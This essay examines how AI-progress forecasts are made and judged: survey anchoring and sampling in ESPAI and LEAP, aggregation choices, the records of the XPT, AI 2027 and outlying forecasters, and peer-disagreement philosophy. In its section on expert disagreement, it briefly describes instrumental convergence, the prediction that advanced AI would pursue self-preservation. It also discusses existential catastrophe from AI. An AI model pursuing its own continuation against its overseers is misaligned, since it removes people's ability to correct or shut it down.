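Forecasters can anchor on a number in the question even when nobody shows them another person's forecast. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* describes an experiment, published by the institute in 2023, on how people estimate very small risks. It reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When people first saw the odds of some rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues describe the participants as college graduates and report a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude for the risk from AI.

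One of the rare events was death by lightning, with odds of 1 in 300,000. The participants' median answer was fifty times lower, so they were not just repeating this number. They may have taken it as a hint about the kind of answer the researchers expected, or it may have reminded them how small a probability can be. The change of format could also have had a large effect. Many people who type a percentage will choose a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. People answering in odds can write "1 in a million" as easily as "1 in 100". The researchers changed the examples and the format together, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

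The result raises the question of whether AI researchers who answer 5% in ESPAI mean something much smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey argues that they probably don't. Someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that they all meant tiny risks. Finally, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had probably come across other small probabilities, but their estimates were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher.

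These are good reasons to believe that respondents meant roughly what they wrote, but they don't show that the same researchers would have written 5% if they had first read the lightning example. The organizers could test this by giving the example to a random half of respondents in their next survey.

A question can also anchor people through the scenarios it offers. LEAP's question about progress by 2030, which asked for shares of the panel rather than probabilities, offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. *A major flaw* objects that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours and can make a song as good as a major label's, and household robots can make coffee. Metaculus, whose users tend to expect fast progress, predicted that robots able to do various chores would not arrive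 until mid-2032. A panelist who expected AI to stall had no matching scenario, and the word "slow" may have made rapid progress seem normal to everyone else.

A researcher from the Forecasting Research Institute defended the design in a reply. Panelists had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. More scenarios would have made the survey longer, and tired people give worse answers. Most of LEAP's other questions are about measurable events and do not use these scenarios. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

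The "best match" rule gives skeptics a correct answer, but it doesn't prevent anchoring, which can influence even people who understand the question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had advanced faster than most LEAP panelists expected. This makes the slow scenario look less ambitious now, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, because a badly designed question can still push people toward the truth. To measure anchoring, the institute would have to show a random half of the panel a version in which the slowest scenario is stagnation. The researcher wrote that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the institute will publish more about them.

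### Who is invited and who replies

Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the questions are worded. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff of the AI company Anthropic with the US public. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

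Some of this gap probably reflects knowledge. Of the staff who use AI at work, 59% said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other US adults who use it at work, so the staff had seen more of what AI can do. But they also use the same tools, talk to the same colleagues and have a stake in the same company. People who expect AI to stall have little reason to apply for a job there. A poll of a thousand such employees would contain far fewer than a thousand independent judgments, even if they all answered privately.

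AI researchers in general are a more varied group, but they are also self-selected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. To avoid adding to this bias, ESPAI's organizers invited everyone they could reach from the six venues and offered $50 for taking part.

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), an EA Forum post, summarizes a survey that only 15% of the invited researchers answered. A reader of the post objected that many researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, but they were fewer than 9% of the people invited. In principle, if everyone who didn't respond would have given less than 5%, more than 90% of the invited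 researchers would be below that level.

The response rate alone cannot rule out that people worried about AI were more likely to take part, but other evidence makes this very unlikely. According to the *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which means few quit at the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Worry about AI cannot have been their main reason for taking part.

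Opinions still influenced some decisions to take part. In the 2024 survey, the organizers asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only twelve gave any, but two of them wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down. The organizers also know of one bias in the opposite direction. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 16% less likely than average to reply. Those who did reply expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. A sample more representative in this respect would therefore have produced somewhat earlier dates and higher risk estimates.

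Some groups give high estimates even when their answers are anonymous. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* considered whether people give lower numbers in public than in anonymous surveys, as the theory of reputational herding might suggest, but pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced notably lower estimates than that one. Anonymity cannot explain a difference between anonymous surveys, so the difference probably comes from the choice of participants or questions.

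Respondents also follow the same news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 survey invited researchers from more venues, but that alone does not explain the change, because researchers from the two venues covered by both surveys gave much the same answers as the full 2023 sample. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average. A smaller shift was to be expected, since those tasks were already forecast to come much sooner, but respondents still seem to have changed their general outlook on AI more than their view of any particular task. They may all have had good reasons, but if the year's news was misleading about the long run, their forecasts would share the same error.

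### Are unconcerned experts uninformed?

Whether experts agree may depend on whether they have read the same things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies. "P(doom)" commonly means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, including self-preservation.

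People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that humans could always switch them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Someone who gives all three answers may hold one underlying view of AI, so the answers shouldn't count as three separate reasons for low concern. Likewise, the three opposite answers shouldn't count as separate reasons for high concern.

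Field thinks many experts are unconcerned because they have never encountered the basic arguments. If so, their low concern is weak evidence about whether the arguments are good, and explaining the arguments should make some of them more worried. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read about it and learn the vocabulary, while those who hear the main argument and find it weak have no reason to continue. The experts who know the most about AI safety would then agree partly because the skeptics stopped reading early.

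Field's recruitment method makes this second explanation hard to dismiss. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also based. They had chosen to apply to it and had presumably discussed the same questions with one another. They were also slightly less familiar than the other experts with technical ideas from ordinary machine learning, so each group could attribute the disagreement to the other's lack of knowledge.

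Other evidence suggests that ignorance is at most part of the explanation. ESPAI respondents who had barely thought about superhuman AI gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else. In the XPT, superforecasters remained much less worried than the AI experts even after arguing with them at length. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although most knew little about instrumental convergence.

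In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. But every average reported for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. According to the abstract, 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But in a table in the same paper, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which would mean that 37% knew at least a little about it. The link between familiarity and concern may well be real, but the survey is too small to show how strong it is.

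### From thousands of answers to one date

Each ESPAI respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts drew a curve through each person's three points, then combined the curves to produce the survey's headline date. They had to make choices at both steps, and these choices apply to everyone's answers at once.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of the points but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This corrected some badly distorted individual forecasts but hardly changed the combined one.

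The choice between the mean and the median matters much more. Suppose seven of ten experts give a milestone a 1% chance by 2050, and the other three give it 80%. The mean is about 25% and the median is 1%. If seven give it 99% by 2150 and the other three give it 20%, the mean is about 75% and the median is 99%. The median therefore starts lower, ends higher and makes the group look more certain about when the change will come. Adamczewski found this pattern for both general questions and for all four occupations.

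Grace and colleagues used the mean and reported tasks and occupations separately. Adamczewski used the median and combined the two questions:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 for occupations is Adamczewski's figure, close to the published 2116. The date in the first row is 26 years earlier than the date in the last, so people who read only one of these rows will get different ideas of when AI researchers expect human-level AI. Adamczewski found that others had repeated the tasks result far more often than the occupations result, so much of the public may know only the earlier date. The last row isn't clearly better, because Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience and had very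 low confidence that it was an improvement.

A single date also doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. In the combined analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Part of this spread comes from the two wordings, but people who saw the same question also disagreed widely. The curves fitted to individual answers about occupations put the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2100 near 0% for many respondents and near 100% for many others. When a group is split like this, a few people can move the median a long way. If 51 people say 95% and 49 say 5%, the median is 95%, but if two of the 51 switch to 5%, the median falls to 5%.

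A forecaster can therefore be far from the headline median and still agree with many other respondents. Someone who gives a 60% chance by 2048 is far above the median of 20%, but about a quarter of respondents went at least as high. Respondents seem to underestimate this disagreement. Of the 671 who compared their own date for machines that can do every task with the typical researcher's, only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot". But among those who gave a number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20, with about 15% saying seven or fewer and another 15% saying fifty or more.

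The newest ESPAI results show how hard it is to interpret a small change from one survey to the next. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, released in September 2026, presents answers from December 2024. According to its full title, researchers expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought", but at least one forecast seems to have moved later. In 2023, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. Todd gives the 2024 figure as about 2054.

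The four-year shift may have occurred because researchers became more doubtful about mathematics or because a different mix of people replied. The analysis may also have changed, since Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use the new code in future surveys. The shift is small compared with the error that most respondents probably shared. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in the month the survey came out, about 28 years ahead of the median forecast.

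## The record of outlying forecasts about AI

AI has recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected, in mathematics and in other fields. Outlying forecasters who predicted rapid progress have therefore done well on many questions, although some also made confident predictions that failed. Their successes are closely related, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

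By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group of forecasters assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

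| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts, who were the minority in the tournament, did better on all four outcomes. Neither group did well, since even the experts gave each one less than a 50% chance.

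The last column shows how many times more probable the experts had thought each result than the superforecasters had. Only if each group regarded the four results as independent could someone who at first trusted both groups equally multiply the four ratios, which would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI. But then the superforecasters would have put the chance of all four results happening at about 1 in 32,000, and hardly any of them can have believed that. Better language models raise scores on all these tests at once, so anyone who had learned in 2023 that AI was far ahead of schedule on MATH would have raised their other three forecasts too.

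If the results were instead so dependent that Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold. That was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, so the ratio would be only 3.7. A realistic ratio probably lies between 3.7 and 65. It favors the experts, but its strength as evidence is closer to that of one surprise than of four.

Across all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the XPT's groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. The institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million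 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only about AI. A general rule of siding with the more enthusiastic group would therefore have failed in one of the two fields.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These methods suit questions about unlikely events that do not happen or quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that this median beat assuming no change, but none that it beat extending the trend. By contrast, Metaculus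 found in an earlier analysis of its own AI questions that the community prediction clearly outperformed naive baselines. The results may differ because the two analyses covered different questions.

### What LEAP's panelists expected

Forecasts from 2025 have fared much the same as those from 2022. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and others with what had happened by October 2026. On two of the tests, Todd gives exact figures only for his own forecasts, but these were higher than most:

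| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
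| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to do tasks that take a skilled person six hours. That forecast still looked about right in October. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

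The largest surprise was in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters about AI's test scores, had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at only 7%.

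When an event given a 6% chance happens, that does not prove the forecast was bad, since about one in seventeen such events should happen. But this surprise and the others in the table were all in the same direction. Because they share causes, as the XPT's four results did, they are strong evidence that the panel had underestimated the overall pace of AI, but weak evidence about narrower questions, such as whether it also underestimated AI's effect on jobs.

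Todd gives two reasons for his own errors that probably applied to many others. In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate it had reached in 2024 or return to the earlier one, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. Someone who sees a rise of two points and expects another two will forecast far too low, and hundreds of panelists could make this mistake independently.

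The majority was right about some things. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a different survey, in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, respondents expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. Raising the median on the assumption that forecasters underestimate AI would have made the SWE-bench forecast worse.

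### Outliers who missed

Confident predictions of rapid progress have often not come true by their stated dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public claims about AI. By September 2026, five had been resolved, and four of those were wrong.

The oldest forecast in the ledger is from 2016, when the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still has too few. The ledger's grade is based on jobs, whereas Hinton's prediction was about performance. But his advice to stop training radiologists only made sense if hospitals would soon stop needing them, and a country that had followed it would now have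 an even worse shortage.

The other three failures all concern 2025. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code. The one success is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought this more likely than Christiano did, so the ledger may overstate how firmly he predicted it.

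One success in five does not mean that 80% of outlying forecasts fail, because the ledger is a selection of the loudest claims, which people make partly to attract attention. It also counts every miss equally, however close. Todd concludes that over the past 18 months, AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months generally happened within six to 18 months. The two accounts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a failure in the ledger but a fairly good forecast of the date. For example, the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as no, but anyone who answered yes was off by less than nine months, since AI had reached 94% by the following September. The median ESPAI forecast for a famous mathematical problem, by contrast, was off by 28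 years.

Todd's rule does not excuse Hinton's or Musk's forecasts, though. AI was not replacing radiologists two years after Hinton's deadline. We also can't use a pattern found in forecasts made six months ahead to judge how far to trust a company leader's forecast for 2035.

Cautious forecasts of rapid AI progress have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast. In that scenario, AI could by August have succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The length of task AI could complete was instead doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical 210 days but much slower than the scenario required.

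Skeptics have made the same kind of error. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus often disagrees with most AI forecasters, but on this question he was closer to them than Schmidt was. A year later, the best forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, though unlike Marcus they allowed for being wrong. One failed forecast is little evidence about the rest of Marcus's record, or Hinton's. Someone who had dismissed Musk's prediction for 2025 just as strongly would have been right.

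Forecasts of early and late dates also fail at different times. A claim that AGI will arrive by 2025 fails on the first day of 2026. A claim that it will not arrive before 2060 can fail on any day before then, but nobody can confirm it until 2060. A list of settled predictions will therefore contain many forecasts that proved too early and some that proved too late, but no correct forecasts that something would take 35 years. Skeptics can still earn credit sooner if they give probabilities for nearer dates.

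### How *AI 2027* has held up

The most detailed outlying forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on April 3, 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later because they thought a long delay more likely than an arrival well before 2027.

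The AI 2027 team filled its scenario with numbers so that readers could check it, and has graded its own predictions several times. For each prediction, the team estimates how fast reality moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. The estimate rose to about 75% in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%.

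At 65% of the scenario's pace, the developments it places at the start of 2027, about 21 months after its publication, would take 21/0.65, or 32 months, and so occur in December 2027. The scenario places superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. It would instead arrive in mid-2029 at 65% of the pace, in early 2029 at 70% and in spring 2028 at 90%. These dates assume that AI continues at the same pace relative to the scenario, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow somewhat as growth in computing power and staff slowed.

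The overall figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company. In the scenario, China also combines its AI companies into a single national effort by mid-2026, which Lifland and colleagues count as a miss.

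The grade also depends on choices that the graders make. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The length of software task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace expected under the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the erroneous graph they had published with the scenario. A higher number makes Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario look better, so one could want someone else to choose among such options without suspecting them of dishonesty. In February, they chose the lower figure.

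Events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it a remarkably good forecast by the standards of the XPT and LEAP. But its most important predictions are still unresolved, and its accuracy so far does not establish that they are right. AI could follow the scenario closely through 2026 and then stall before it can do research without people, or it could move faster. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up its own development by about as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

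The group has moved its forecasts in both directions. After publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later. At the start of 2026, his median date for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, their medians had returned to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that new models kept to the faster trend in METR's measurements and that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. Kokotajlo was impressed enough to cut the length of task he thought an automated coder must be able to handle from three years of human work to one. In November, both expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

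It is a good sign when a forecaster moves her dates both earlier and later, though someone who overreacts to every new AI model will do this too. If readers could predict that her next change would be toward a later date, she should have made that change already. Forecasts of a yes-or-no event allow a simple check for overreaction. If Ana starts at 50% and responds correctly to all the evidence, the squares of her changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. If she goes from 50% to 20% and then to 60%, her squared changes are 0.09 and 0.16, which already total 0.25 while the question is still open. This can happen to any forecaster once, but if it happens on most of Ana's questions, she is overreacting.

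Forecasters can also overreact when they grade themselves. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that his original median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the group's model, which had given December 2028. Three months later, he expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027, which would make the model's date more accurate. Since August, the group has said its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Nobody will be able to score those forecasts if governments or companies slow AI down.

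### What one spectacular hit proves

People who correctly predict something that almost nobody expected become famous for it, but they may be worse forecasters than their peers. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) derived this from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The economists who had been right with a prediction far from the consensus were among the least accurate overall. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after a Californian jeans manufacturer told him that it could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the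 two preceding periods.

This is because extreme events are rare, so even good evidence for one seldom makes it likely. Suppose a dramatic leap in AI happens in 5% of years. Every forecaster gets a hint beforehand in 60% of the years with a leap, but also in 10% of the years without one. In a hundred years, we would expect 3 hints that are followed by a leap and 9.5 that are not, so the chance of a leap after a hint is 3/12.5, or 24%. After a hint, Ben correctly forecasts 24%, while Chloe overreacts and forecasts 90%. Without a hint, both forecast 2%.

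Chloe's long-run average squared error is about 0.097, and Ben's is about 0.042. But when a leap follows a hint, newspapers will report that Chloe saw it coming and Ben did not. Only forecasters like Chloe ever call a leap in this example, so readers who pick experts because they called the last one will always pick the worse forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's warning that "a procession of cranks" may win the prizes for forecaster of the year.

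Scoring people only on dramatic events has the same effect, even if they make many forecasts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that could be predicted and a random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. Another always gave the long-run average. The third, an "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Their average squared errors were:

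| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always gives the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes were high mostly because their random part happened to be large, so anyone who always guesses too high will come close to them. A review that looks only at AI's most surprising achievements will likewise favor people who always predict surprises. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. To judge Chloe, one would count how often she was right across all the occasions when she said 90%, which in the example is 24% of the time.

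Denrell and Fang's result depends on the consensus being about right on average, which may not hold for AI. Inflation usually returns to normal after an extreme year, whereas AI's abilities have kept growing. Suppose leaps happen in 30% of years, but Ben and Chloe both believe the old figure of 5%. The chance of a leap after a hint is now 72%. Ben still says 24%, which is 48 points too low, while Chloe's 90% is only 18 points too high. Her overreaction partly cancels the error they share, so she becomes the better forecaster. The XPT and LEAP results suggest that AI forecasters were recently more like Ben in this second case than in the first. But Chloe has not shown better judgment, because she would be the worse forecaster again if progress slowed to the old rate.

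### Telling skill from luck

If enough people make unlikely predictions, some will be right by chance. Suppose a thousand people each predict an event that has a 5% chance of happening, and each chooses a different kind of event. Ten of them have real insight and are right 30% of the time. The rest are guessing. The table shows how many can expect an unbroken run of successes:

| Successes in a row | Guessers | Skilled people | Chance that a successful person is skilled |
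|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 3 | 6% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 69% |

One success makes a person about six times as likely to be skilled, but 94% of those who succeed once were guessing. Even two successes are more likely to come from luck than skill. Denrell has made the same point about bold predictions. The successes must also be independent to count separately. Someone who correctly predicted both Olympiad gold and the solution of a Millennium Prize problem may have had one insight, or one lucky guess, that AI would become good at mathematics. That person's record belongs nearer the first row of the table than the second.

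Readers also need to know how many predictions a person has made. If Ana makes twenty bold predictions, each with a 5% chance, she has a 64% chance of getting at least one right without any skill. A person with a famous success but no list of earlier forecasts could easily have succeeded the same way. *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2023) points out that success can also bring further success. A forecaster who becomes famous for a lucky guess may gain access to people inside AI companies and then forecast well because of what those people say.

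Many questions are needed to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate when their forecasts differ moderately. Suppose Ben gives each of several independent events a 20% chance, Chloe gives each 40%, and Chloe is right. It takes about 29 events on average before the results favor her by 20 to 1. The XPT has 38 resolved questions, only some of them about AI, and the results on those are correlated. It is therefore unsurprising that the tournament could not establish which group forecasts better, and even less surprising that short-run accuracy was unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk.

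Todd published a range with each of his five formal forecasts, and says that three of the outcomes fell within their ranges. If these were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five about a quarter of the time. Five forecasts are too few to show whether he was overconfident, particularly since both misses were on tests where AI improved faster than expected.

Comparing a forecast with a simple trend is a harder test than comparing it with other people's forecasts. During rapid growth, anyone who extends the trend will beat a cautious majority without any special understanding of AI. A dissenter shows more skill by predicting where the trend will change. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to do this by describing how AI would begin to speed up its own development, and their forecast of the size of that speedup in November 2026 is one of their better results. However,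 their own later model made a speedup that large look very unlikely, so they had stopped expecting it by the time it happened.

Detailed near-term predictions let outsiders check a dissenter's reasoning before the main question is settled. *AI 2027* included dozens of them. On one measure, AI moved at a fifth of the expected pace, and if it had been that slow on every measure, the forecasters would have had to explain the error. A skeptic could make similar predictions by naming tasks that AI will still fail at in a year and stating how likely that is.

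## When holding out against the majority is justified

Most people who dissent about AI don't have a record long enough to prove their skill. They have to decide how far to trust their own judgment when equally capable people disagree with them, and philosophers have proposed several answers.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Her nine colleagues put the chance at 1%. All ten have read the same reports and have been equally accurate on other questions. Ben is in the opposite position, at 1% among nine colleagues who say 20%.

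### Giving every peer equal weight

Elga (2006) argued in *Reflection and Disagreement* that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Elga defines a peer as someone you would have expected, before thinking about the question, to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree.

Suppose you and a friend watch a series of close horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time, then after a hundred disagreements you could be over 99.99% sure that you had been right more often than your friend. You would conclude that you were the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you can be only 50% confident each time.

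The argument assumes that you considered your friend an equally good judge before you disagreed, and that the disagreement alone cannot show which of you is the better one. A dissenter who wants to hold out will usually have to deny that the others are equally good judges.

Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that holding out requires a reason independent of the disagreement. In one example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have often done before with equal success. The first gets $43 each and the second gets $45. Christensen thinks each should find the two answers about equally likely. The first friend can't argue "it's $43, so $45 is wrong", because that assumes the answer in dispute. An independent reason would be, for example, that the second friend had drunk more wine. If the second friend had instead said $450, more than the whole bill,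 the first could dismiss that answer. The first would have checked $43 against the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second evidently would not have checked.

Ana therefore can't use her belief that AI is dangerous as a reason to think her colleagues have misjudged the danger. If she has no other reason, a simple average of all ten forecasts would lower hers to 2.9%. The same method would raise Ben's forecast to 18.1%. Elga's view does not always require a simple average, and other ways of combining forecasts give different numbers.

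Elga's definition of a peer allows a large exception to the rule that peers' views deserve equal weight. In one of his examples, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and have discussed related questions, such as whether people have souls. Ann thinks Beth got most of those wrong, so she would not expect Beth to be right about abortion either. Ann therefore doesn't regard Beth as a peer on this subject and doesn't have to give her view equal weight. A forecaster may likewise think her colleagues are wrong about how easily people could control a superhuman AI, and so doubt their judgment of the overall risk.

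Many people probably treat their opponents on AI this way, but the same argument can be used to defend bad reasoning as well as good. Ana's colleagues can use it against her, and then neither side ever has to change its view. Elga accepts that when two people disagree about nearly everything relevant, they may have no common ground from which to rate each other. But people who share much of their outlook must still give each other's views significant weight. AI forecasters often have some common ground, since they can at least compare their records on questions with known answers.

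### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence people are disagreeing about. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence, and one ends up at 80% and the other at 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, so the person who judged the evidence correctly has to move as far as the person who misjudged it. Kelly holds that what they should believe depends on everything they know, including the original evidence and each other's opinions.

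The problem is worse when both people are wrong. If the evidence supports 30% but one says 70% and the other says 90%, the equal weight view requires both to believe 80%. Kelly doubts that averaging two mistaken estimates is enough to make the result reasonable.

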